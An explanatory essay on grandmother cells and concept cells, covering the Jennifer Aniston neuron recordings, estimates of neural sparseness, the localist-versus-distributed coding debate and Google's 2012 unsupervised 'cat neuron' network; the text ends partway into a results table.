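# "Cat neurons" and "grandmother neurons" in the press of the 2010s, and what single units show

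## Grandmother cells, and what calling a unit a detector claims

In the 2010s, newspapers, magazines and laboratory blogs often reported that a single neuron detected a single thing. Some stories described a cell in a human brain that was said to detect the actress Jennifer Aniston. Others described a unit in an artificial neural network that was said to detect cats or the sentiment of product reviews. These reports were based on real measurements, but calling a unit a "cat neuron" can be a modest claim or a very strong one, and a measurement that supports the modest claim may be irrelevant to the strong one.

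### Units, layers and activations

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a great many small calculations. The element that carries out one of these calculations is a unit. It takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

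a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so the unit outputs zero for many inputs and a positive number for some. Units are arranged in layers, and those in one layer typically take the activations of the previous layer as input and pass their own to the next. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples. In networks for images, a unit often applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so its output is a map of numbers instead of a single number.

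A brain cell sends out brief electrical pulses, which a researcher records with an electrode and counts over a window of time, such as the second after a picture appears. The electrode may pick up one cell (a single-unit recording) or a few neighbours that the researcher cannot tell apart (a multi-unit recording). The count varies between showings of the same picture. A session with a patient leaves time for only about a hundred pictures, and the electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Anyone who has the weights of an artificial network can read every unit exactly, for millions of inputs, and can alter a unit and run the network again. Claims about single units are therefore much easier to test in artificial networks than in brains.

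### A joke, a theory and a doctrine

The term "grandmother cell", for a neuron that stands for one thing, is older than any of these stories and began as a joke. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students about a fictitious neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. The surgeon removed these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy woke up remembering the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but not who had cooked them. He still understood what a mother was but could not remember his own. Akakhievitch then moved on to grandmother cells.

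Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, dates the parable to 1967 in his abstract and to "around 1969" in his text. The philosopher of science Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, gives 1969, which fits better because Roth's novel came out that year. In the parable, thousands of cells rather than one stand for the mother, and the surgeon tests his idea by removing them. The term spread without the parable, which, as Barwich notes, remained largely unknown until the mid-1990s.

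The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a serious version of the idea in 1967. His "gnostic units" were single cells at the top of the visual system that each stood for a familiar face, object or place. He built on three kinds of evidence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific patterns, and over a wider range of positions. Damage to the inferior temporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, impaired visual recognition in monkeys. Some patients with local brain damage lost the ability to recognise one class of things, such as faces. Konorski proposed that cells become increasingly specific all the way up to gnostic units, which he grouped into "gnostic fields", one for each class.

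According to Gross, Lettvin knew nothing of Konorski's proposal. Popular accounts have simplified the history. For example, Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?* says Lettvin gave Konorski's neurons a nickname.

Gross's own laboratory reported cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took them as confirmation. Gross is more careful, because a strict grandmother cell would have to respond to one face and no other, at any size, orientation or colour, and most face cells don't meet that standard. Even the most selective ones usually fire to a variety of faces, though more weakly.

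In his 1972 article "Single Units and Sensation", the British vision scientist Horace Barlow took a position in between. He suggested that a small number of cells might represent the many dimensions of what a person sees, and rejected the grandmother cell because one cell could not. He called them cardinal cells, in answer to the "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness. Cardinals rank below the pope, and there are more of them. The article opens with five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. The fourth holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word names. The fifth holds that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present, which is close to the later idea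 of a detector.

By 2002 nearly every introductory textbook mentioned the grandmother cell, often as what Gross called a "straw man or foil" for the view that a pattern across many cells represents each thing. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, the psychologist Bowers objects that critics keep refuting a theory nobody holds. In the version he defends, only familiar things have grandmother cells, a cell can respond weakly to similar things, and a thing is recognised when its cell's firing passes a threshold. He argues that failing to find cells for unfamiliar faces is therefore not evidence against this version. The science writer Zimmer (2009) presented Bowers's work in a *Discover* column as a call to take Dr. Akakhievitch seriously.

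Bowers includes people like your grandmother among "familiar categories", but a commenter on his essay replied that your grandmother is one person, not a category. Barwich finds the same ambiguity throughout the literature, between a cell for *my* grandmother and a cell for *a* grandmother. Barwich also argues that treating grandmother cells and gnostic units as the same thing hides real differences in how the brain might encode things. On the strict reading, a neuron for one particular cat would be a grandmother cell, but a neuron for cats in general would not.

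### One unit per concept, or many

Suppose a layer has three units and has to represent three concepts. The table gives the activations of units 1, 2 and 3, in that order, under three alternative codes.

| Code | Cat | Face | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one unit for each concept | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sparse: a few shared units for each concept | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Dense: every unit active for every concept | 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 |

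A realistic sparse code would have a handful of active units out of hundreds or thousands, rather than two out of three. In both the sparse and dense codes in the table, each concept is a pattern across units and each unit takes part in more than one concept, so both are distributed representations.

Suppose that an experimenter records only unit 1 and shows it only cats and faces. Its activations are 1 and 0 under both the local and sparse codes, and 0.9 and 0.3 under the dense code, so it looks like a cat unit under all three. If the experimenter also showed it cars, unit 1 would respond to them as strongly as to cats under the sparse code. Under the dense code, it would still respond most to cats.

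The main argument against local codes is their limited capacity. Földiák points out in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that a local code can represent only as many states as it has units. With N units that are either on or off, there are N possible patterns in a local code, N!/(k!(N − k)!) in a code with exactly k active units, and 2ᴺ in a code that allows any combination. For 100 units, a local code has 100 patterns, a sparse code with five active units has about 75 million, and an unrestricted code has about 10³⁰.

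Codes also differ in ways other than capacity. According to Földiák, local codes learn very fast and avoid interference between memories, but they cannot generalise or tolerate faults, so losing a unit means losing its concept. Dense codes tolerate damage well but learn slowly and can hold only one item at a time. Sparse codes do reasonably well on all these counts and can hold several items. The table shows why sparseness helps with this. With only three units, a cat and a face together switch on all three, and so do a cat and a car. When five units out of a hundred are active, such collisions are much rarer.

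No sharp line separates local from distributed codes. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, argue that individual neurons do the same thing in both, which is to respond to certain patterns in their input, and that one population of neurons should be able to produce either kind of code as the task requires. Finding one very selective unit is therefore weak evidence about how the rest of the layer works.

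### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a unit "a cat neuron" may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What it says of the unit |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | It responds more to cats than to other things |
| Detection | Its activation tells cats from everything else |
| Cause | The network, or the brain, uses it to recognise cats |
| Exclusiveness | No other unit does this job, and this unit does no other job |
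| Basis | Single units are the right parts to study |

Selectivity is the weakest claim. To test it, a researcher shows the unit cats and other things and compares the average responses. The result depends on what the other things are, as the example of the cars showed, and the averages can differ clearly even when the responses overlap a great deal. Suppose the activations for cats and non-cats form two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart. With a threshold halfway between the centres, 69 percent of the cats exceed it, but so do 31 percent of the non-cats.

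Detection has to do with that overlap. To test it, a researcher fixes a threshold, treats every activation above it as the answer "cat", and counts four outcomes: true positives (TP, cats above the threshold), false negatives (FN, cats below it), false positives (FP, other things above it) and true negatives (TN, other things below it). Three ratios summarise the counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of cats that the unit catches.
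- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of other things that it correctly passes over.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its "cat" answers that are right.

Precision depends heavily on how common cats are in the test set. Suppose a unit has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. On 100 pictures of cats and 100 other pictures, it gives 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of about 95 percent. On 10,000 pictures of which 100 show cats, it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and precision falls to about 15 percent. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here because a unit that never fires would be 99 percent accurate on the larger set. A gallery of the ten pictures that activate a unit most strongly is also not enough to show that it detects cats reliably. If all ten show cats, precision is perfect at that very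 high threshold, but the unit may have missed the other 90 cats.

A unit may detect something perfectly and still have no effect on what the network does. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, blood sugar and so on, and uses a trained neural network to serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. One extra output unit drives only a lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. The lamp always indicates the meal correctly but plays no part in serving it. To support the claim that a unit helps a network recognize cats, a researcher therefore has to switch the unit off, see whether recognition of cats suffers, and compare the damage with that from switching off other units.

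Thomas and French argue that selective cells in the brain may be like the lamp. Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while it distinguished trees from other things. From these recordings, a classification program could tell which kind of picture the monkey had seen 83 percent of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both and preferred one made the program much less accurate. The category-selective neurons were also poor detectors, since none responded to every example of its category. However, the researchers left neurons out of the data and did not disable them in the monkey. The result therefore shows which neurons a program could use to tell the categories apart, and these need not be the ones the monkey's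 brain uses.

Their other argument is that no patient seems to have lost the ability to recognise just one person while still recognising everyone else. That would be evidence against the idea that recognising a person depends on a small cluster of cells. It would be much weaker evidence if the cells for each person were scattered among the cells for others, because no ordinary injury would damage only one person's cells.

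To call a unit an exclusive detector is to claim both that no other unit does its job and that it does no other job. The first claim was never part of the original idea. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Gross allows for many grandmother cells with the same response, so that the loss of one or two might go unnoticed. This redundancy also complicates tests of cause, because if recognition survives the removal of a unit, the unit may have played no part in it, or other units may have made up for the loss. News stories often make the second claim with the word "only", as when Scientific American wrote of a neuron that "fires only when the actor Halle Berry comes into view". No experiment can test a unit on everything, so the evidence can at most support "only, among the things the researchers tried". The strength of that evidence depends on how many things they tried and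 how varied those things were.

The claim about the basis is the easiest of the five to miss, because researchers choose to look at single units before they measure anything. Barlow defended it openly in his first dogma, which holds that a description of what single nerve cells do, and how they influence one another, is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. The vision scientist David Marr, in a passage that Information Philosopher also reprints, agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but objected that the dogma leaves out the theory of what the system is computing and why.

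There is also a more mathematical objection. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and a researcher can study any weighted combination of them, which is called a direction. A single unit is a direction in which all the weights but one are zero. In the sparse code above, no single unit picks out cats, since unit 1 also responds to cars and unit 2 to faces. But the combination a₁ + a₂ − a₃ equals 2 for a cat and 0 for a face or a car. Someone checking the layer one unit at a time would find no cat detector, although the layer separates cats from the rest perfectly. Evidence for the basis claim would therefore have to show that single units are easier to interpret, or more important to what the network does, than other directions in the same layer.

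## The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best known of the single-neuron stories began in June 2005, when *Nature* published *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, by Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues. Google's researchers cited it seven years later in their paper on a "cat neuron". People still use it as the standard example of a brain cell that stands for one person, which is more than the paper claimed.

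The recordings came from eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for 7 to 10 days to find out where the seizures began, and each electrode carried fine wires that could pick up the pulses of nearby cells. The electrode locations were chosen only for medical reasons. The study used the electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and that people need for forming lasting memories.

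In earlier, unpublished recordings, the team had seen one unit respond only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, another only to the Beatles, and another only to cartoons from *The Simpsons*. These units might respond to the person, or to something the pictures shared, such as a colour or a pose. To tell which, the researchers needed many pictures of the same person that differed as much as possible. They called a unit invariant if different pictures of one person, place or thing activated it "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely".

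### Screening and testing

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects in a screening session. The team chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient. In *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, Quian Quiroga (2013) recalls a soccer fan with a neuron that responded to Diego Maradona. For a patient obsessed with the *Rocky* films, Quian Quiroga tried one character after another until a neuron fired in response to Mr. T.

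The researchers quickly analysed the results and then ran a testing session, with three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had drawn a response. The 21 testing sessions averaged 89 pictures each. Most were views of about 14 people or things, and the rest were single pictures of others. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.

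A unit counted as responding to a picture if, over the six showings, it fired a median of at least two pulses between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. That median also had to be more than five standard deviations above the unit's average count before pictures appeared.

| Group | All units | Single-unit | Multi-unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 343 | 650 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 |
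| Invariant | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| Invariant, but for two people or things | 8 | 2 | 6 |

To test for invariance, the researchers lowered a response threshold step by step. At each step they computed the share of pictures of the person that evoked a response above it, and the same share for all other pictures. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a random picture of the person evokes a stronger response than a random other picture, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random groups with the same number of pictures and called the unit invariant if the area for the real group was larger than all 99. The areas for the 51 invariant units ranged from 0.76 to 1, with a median of 0.94. The method tests detection as well as selectivity, and most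 of the 51 units did well on it, at least for the pictures in the session.

Of the 51 units, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. Thirty were single units and 21 were multi-units, which may have combined signals from more than one neuron. Six of the multi-units had double preferences, compared with two of the single units, as one would expect if some multi-units mixed two cells with different preferences.

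### The Aniston and Berry units

The Aniston unit was a single unit in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It averaged only 0.02 pulses in the 0.7 seconds before a picture appeared. It fired to all seven pictures that showed Jennifer Aniston by herself, with about five pulses between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared, and hardly at all to other faces, animals or buildings. The area under its ROC curve was 1.

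However, the unit did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, then her husband, and the researchers counted those pictures among the "other" pictures when they calculated the area. The perfect score is therefore for detecting pictures of Aniston on her own, not all pictures of her.

The Halle Berry unit, in the right hippocampus of another patient, is stronger evidence that a cell can respond to a person rather than to that person's appearance. By Quian Quiroga's count, it responded to four ordinary pictures of Berry, three of her masked and in costume as Catwoman, a caricature of her, and her written name. It did not respond to 78 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks, five caricatures of others, or seven other names. It also did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. A photograph, a drawing and a string of letters share no simple visual feature.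 Eight of the 132 responsive units responded this way to a person or thing and its written name.

A third example, a multi-unit, responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's response matched what the patient believed the picture showed. The researchers therefore treated the two buildings as one landmark in their analysis.

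### Second preferences

The search procedure was good at finding one thing that a unit responded to but poor at finding a second. The testing session concentrated on the people and things that had drawn responses in the morning, and it covered only about a dozen others in any depth. The researchers also could not tell what the 861 unresponsive units might have responded to.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming that single neurons code uniquely for one thing. Some units responded to more than one person or object. The sessions were short, so they could test only a tiny part of what a patient might see. And they had found effective pictures so quickly that each cell probably responds to more than one kind of picture.

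A rough calculation shows how strong the third reason is. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. The chance that a set of 94 pictures includes the one a given cell responds to is about 0.5 percent, so about five of the 993 units should respond. The researchers found 132 that did. They chose pictures of things the patients knew well, which raises the odds, but that choice would have to raise them almost thirtyfold to explain the difference.

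The Aniston unit also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Three members of the team, Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch, report this in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013). They saw the response the day after they found the unit, when they repeated the experiment with many more pictures related to Aniston. The electrode may have picked up a different cell by then, as the 2005 paper warns that recording conditions can change within a few hours.

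Other units responded to similar pairs. One fired to Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and another to two basketball players. *A theory of the brain* lists a unit for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower and another for a spider and a snake. In *Friends and grandmothers*, a commentary that Nature printed alongside the original study, the neuroscientist Charles Connor (2005) joked that a code that looks sparse in visual space may be distributed in "sitcom space". He also described a neuron that responded to a less obvious pair, pictures of Aniston with Pitt and of the Sydney Opera House. The patient had seen these pictures close together in the sessions, and Connor suggested that the neuron might have formed a new association between them.

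A follow-up study in 2009 also tested responses to sound. According to Zimmer, in *the legend of grandmother cells continues*, the team analysed signals from 750 electrodes in seven patients and found neurons that responded to a celebrity, such as Oprah Winfrey, whether the patients saw her picture or read or heard her name. Some neurons responded in the same way to members of the research team, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier. *An extension of the localist representation theory* notes that the Winfrey neuron also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

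Quian Quiroga calls such neurons concept cells. The name allows for a cell that responds to several concepts, which he and his co-authors say in Scientific American tend to be closely related. They point out that one could still call the Aniston unit a grandmother cell if its concept is "the two blond women from Friends". But if researchers may widen the concept every time a cell responds to something new, no result could count against the grandmother-cell theory.

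The three authors also don't think the patient needed this neuron to recognise Aniston. They cite the patient H.M., whose surgeon removed the hippocampus and adjoining regions on both sides in 1953. He could still recognise people he knew but could no longer form lasting memories. They argue that concept cells help turn what a person is aware of into memories, such as having seen Aniston's picture. H.M.'s case supports this for the region as a whole, but recordings of when individual cells fired can't show what the patient would have forgotten without them.

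### The coverage

The press began with the strong version of the claim. Gosline (2005), in *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, told New Scientist readers that they probably had at least one such cell if they were obsessed with reruns of *Friends*. Some of this came from the researchers. Koch told her that the brain "wires up and fires very specifically" to family, boyfriends and celebrities, and that the neurons were "very, very specific, much more than people think".

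Gosline's article is more careful than its headline. She wrote that with more time and more pictures the team might well have found other images that activated the Halle Berry neuron, and she reported the response to Kudrow. But she presented Lettvin's parody as a serious proposal and mistook the 132 responsive units for 132 subjects of photographs.

Nature's news service was more cautious. Khamsi (2005) opened *Jennifer Aniston strikes a nerve* by asking whether a single cell in your brain is devoted to Aniston or Clinton, and answered "Maybe so". But she wrote that very few experts believe in grandmother cells, and that the team thought the cells probably responded to a range of items the team had not shown. She quoted Martin Tovee, a neuroscientist who had done similar work in monkeys: "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell".

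Connor's commentary, written for scientists, was in some ways bolder. He wrote that the first example looked "for all the world" like a Jennifer Aniston cell and that the results implied a sparseness "bordering on grandmotherliness". He then argued that the cells probably encode memories rather than visual appearance, which is a substantial qualification because the grandmother cell theory was about how people recognise what they see.

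Barwich credits popular science with reviving the idea of the grandmother cell after 2005. In his *Discover* column, Zimmer wrote that all 51 invariant units fired to only one person or thing, although eight had responded to two. But he also explained that the electrodes could pick up only about 100 neurons and that the patients saw only about 100 pictures, so a neuron that seemed to respond only to Berry might have responded to many things the patients hadn't seen.

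Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* (2013) repeated Koch's remarks from 2005 but corrected the impression that everyone has an Aniston neuron. It also made new mistakes by placing the cell in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and taking the response to Kudrow as a sign that the cell stood for Rachel, Aniston's character in *Friends*. Kudrow played a different character, so an association between the two actresses is a better explanation.

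The boldest headline, "A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept", appeared above an article by the researchers themselves. In the article, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch reject that claim, writing that they often find neurons that respond to more than one concept. They add that finding one Aniston neuron strongly suggests there are others, since the chance of hitting the only one among billions would be minuscule. The line under the headline also refers to a "set of corresponding neurons". In the print edition, the article was titled "Brain Cells for Grandmother".

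### How many cells, and how many concepts

Nobody can directly count the cells that respond to Aniston, or the things that make one cell respond. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated both numbers in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), using 1,425 units that their group had recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients.

They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given cell respond. If the person knows U things, a strict grandmother cell has a = 1/U. A cell in a fully distributed code responds to half of them, so a = 1/2. Waydo and colleagues treated each response as a yes or a no, and assumed that responses are independent and that all cells have the same a. The probability that a cell responds to exactly r of n pictures is then

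P(r | a) = n!/(r!(n − r)!) · aʳ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʳ

They first treated all values of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to work out how likely each value is, given the cell's responses. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value is 1 percent, but 0.2 percent and 3 percent are also plausible. Because one cell gives so little information about a, they extended the calculation to all the units in a session, including the silent ones.

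The average estimate was 0.54 percent with the strict response criterion used in 2005, and 1.2 percent with a looser criterion of three standard deviations. The authors concluded that the true value is most likely between 0.2 and 1 percent. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at 0.54 percent a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

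On this estimate, New Scientist's readers had millions of Jennifer Aniston cells, and each of those cells also responded to dozens of other things.

A cell that responds to many things can easily look like a cell for one person. Suppose a cell responds to Aniston and to 0.54 percent of everything else, and a testing session includes 13 other people and things chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of them is 0.9946¹³, or about 93 percent. With 80 others, it is still about 65 percent. So if cells respond to about a hundred things each, we should often see a unit that fires only to Aniston in a single session.

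The estimate could be too high because many cells near an electrode stay silent and never enter the data, and because patients saw pictures of things they knew well, which may draw more responses. Waydo and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound. But it could be too low if some of the unresponsive units serve a different function. When the researchers left out half of those units, the estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent. They also considered that the cells might signal how familiar or recent something is. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is currently tracking.

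The assumption that all cells are equally sparse looks doubtful. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, setting a to 0.54 percent predicts that about 16 units will respond to at least one picture and that about 18 pictures will draw a response. On average, only 8 units responded, and 16 pictures drew a response. Lowering a to 0.23 percent gives the right number of units but predicts that only 8 pictures will draw a response. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, but no single value fits both numbers. A mixture of a few fairly responsive cells and many nearly silent ones would fit better, and in that case "50 to 150 things per cell" is an average that may describe few of the cells.

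Popular accounts gave lower numbers, though all were far above one cell per concept. Zimmer reported about 1 million cells per image and a few dozen images per cell. In Scientific American, the researchers credited Waydo with an estimate of "no more than a million or so" and added that the true number might be 10 or 100 times smaller, perhaps close to the 18,000 cells in Lettvin's parable. Nautilus gave a range of 20,000 to 100,000.

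### The dispute of 2008 to 2010

In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried accepted that cells with such sparse and abstract responses could in principle be grandmother cells, but gave several arguments against that reading. Bowers disagreed in *Psychological Review* in 2009. He argued that the question is whether a neuron codes for more than one thing, and that a neuron can respond to several things while coding for only one. He told Zimmer it was striking that a researcher could find a neuron that responds to one face out of a hundred, since in a distributed code each neuron should respond to most or all of them.

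In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), the psychologists Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never explained what "codes for" means. They thought he must be talking about where a system stores its knowledge, and illustrated this with a well-known model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input "blur" activates the unit for "blur" strongly and the unit for "blue" partially. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of one unit, so removing that unit removes the knowledge.

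Recorded activity alone may not reveal where knowledge is stored. Most theories with dedicated units allow for several copies of each unit and for weak responses to similar things. Many units then respond to each thing, and each unit responds to many things, as in a distributed code. This makes it very hard to use the Aniston unit as evidence for either theory.

Plaut and McClelland also objected to Bowers's use of the human recordings because cells in the hippocampus have little direct bearing on his hypothesis, which was about the visual recognition of faces, words and objects. They added that he had misread the estimate by Waydo and colleagues when he suggested that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to might all be the same person. If each cell responded to just one distinct thing, a would equal 1/U, and a value of 0.2 percent would mean that a person knows only 500 things.

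Their last argument was about what counts as "one thing". They wrote that the brain could not have a neuron for every entity a person might encounter, such as a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers, whose theory covers only familiar things, answered that McClelland needs a unit for that tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a unit for tulips in general will do. Bowers had already written in his 2009 article that "no one ever claimed" there were neurons for unfamiliar words, novel faces or novel thoughts.

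Bowers is right about the tulip, but his answer does not help much with the human recordings, because Aniston and Kudrow were both familiar to the patient, as were Skywalker and Yoda. For these cases he has to rely on the recognition threshold in his theory. The Winfrey neuron's weaker response to Goldberg fits that idea. To test it properly, researchers would have to find a cell's threshold and then show that nothing else the patient knows can push the cell's response above it.

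In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) suggested that researchers measure how sparse a code is instead of arguing over whether to call it a local, distributed or grandmother-cell code. They considered these to be regions of one continuum that are hard to tell apart in real data. They also thought that codes might differ between brain areas, with distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas.

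The dispute intensified again in 2017, when Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that neurons in the monkey visual cortex each respond to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", so that a pattern across about 200 of them identifies a face. Quian Quiroga wrote that this might end the debate about grandmother cells in the visual cortex. The study, in which the monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, prompted Bowers's complaint that critics keep refuting a theory nobody holds. He returned to this complaint with Martin and Gale in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

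### Later human recordings

Later studies have looked at what groups of cells in the human medial temporal lobe represent together. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. They trained a program to identify a picture's category from the pattern of activity across the units, and it also worked for pictures not used in training. The population therefore carries information about general categories as well as about particular people and things.

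*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) reports recordings of 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 patients during a visual memory task. The researchers trained a program to use these recordings to tell five categories of pictures apart, then checked which neurons it used and when. They concluded that groups of neurons encode the categories together, with each neuron contributing only during brief parts of the recording.

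That is compatible with Waydo's estimate that a cell responds to fewer than 1 percent of things, because the two studies measured different quantities. Waydo and colleagues counted only strong responses to particular pictures, whereas a program can also use slight preferences. Even a neuron that fires strongly to one particular dog and to nothing else would help a program recognise the category "animal". Many neurons can therefore contribute to a category even if some of them are concept cells.

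## Google's cat neuron: the 2012 experiment

In 2012 a team from Google and Stanford University trained one of the largest artificial neural networks built up to that time. They then checked every unit, which nobody can do with a patient's brain, and found one that responded strongly to human faces, another to human bodies and another to the faces of cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) took its idea from the "grandmother neuron" and cited the 2005 recordings as a sign that some brain cells may be selective even for specific people.

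The team wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces from pictures that nobody had labelled. At the time, programmers usually built a face detector by collecting many pictures and labelling the ones with faces, often drawing a box around each face. If a network could do this without labels, the team suggested informally, then a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

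### Training without labels

The training set contained one 200-by-200-pixel colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a standard face-detection program on 100,000 small patches from these frames, and it found faces in fewer than 3 percent of them. The researchers give no figure for cats, which they describe only as "quite common" on YouTube.

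The network was an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It had three stages of three layers each, nine layers in all:

- In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small window of its input. In the first stage the window is 18 by 18 pixels.
- In the pooling layer, each unit takes the outputs of a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filtering units, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. Its output is high if any of those filtering units responds strongly, so it changes little when a pattern shifts slightly.
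- In the normalisation layer, each unit subtracts the average activity of its neighbours and divides by a measure of how strong that activity is. What remains is how much the unit stands out.

Unlike many image networks, this one had separate weights for each position in the picture, which helps explain why it had about a billion weights. The team noted that the human visual cortex is still about a million times larger.

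Training adjusted the weights of the filtering layers to make the following sum as small as possible over all m training examples:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stage's input for training example i. The weights W₁ turn it into the outputs of the filtering units, and the weights W₂ turn those outputs back into an approximation of the input. The first term is the squared difference between this approximation and the original, so it is small when the filtering units keep the information in the input.

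The second term is the sparsity penalty. Hⱼ contains the fixed weights of pooling unit j, ε is a constant inside the square root, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, scales the penalty. The penalty is roughly the total output of the pooling units. If two filtering units each have an output of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.4, when they belong to the same pool and 2 when they belong to separate pools. Training therefore favours having few pools active at once and puts filters that tend to be active together into the same pool.

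The formula doesn't refer to cats or reward a unit for representing a category. If a cat unit appears, it's a by-product of compressing pictures in which cats are common.

The network was too large for one computer, so the team split each copy of it across 169 machines. They trained five copies in parallel, each on a fifth of the data, and the copies exchanged updates through shared servers. According to the paper, training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Le (2012) gives a training time of one week and a network size of 1.15 billion weights in his conference slides, which have the same title as the paper.

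Research on how networks work has since come to use the term "sparse autoencoder" more narrowly, usually for a second network that researchers train on the activations of a first one to split them into parts that are easier to interpret, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Le's autoencoder was instead trained on pictures, and the cat unit was one of its own units.

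### Finding the cat unit

After training, the researchers did not know what any of the network's many units responded to. They looked first for units that responded to faces. They assembled 37,000 labelled pictures, of which 13,026 were faces from a public collection and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. They resized the pictures to fit the area that a unit at the top of the network takes input from.

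For each unit, they recorded the lowest and highest activation on this set and placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold they treated higher activations as "face" and lower ones as "no face", and calculated the share of correct answers. A unit's score was its accuracy at its best threshold, and they reported the unit with the highest score.

They did the same for cats, with 10,000 pictures of cat faces from another collection and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. For bodies, they used black-and-white pictures from a benchmark collection. They kept the share of pictures showing the target at about 35 percent in all three sets, so always answering "no" is right 64.8 percent of the time. The researchers call this "random guess", although tossing a coin would be right 50 percent of the time.

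| Method | Cats | Faces | Bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
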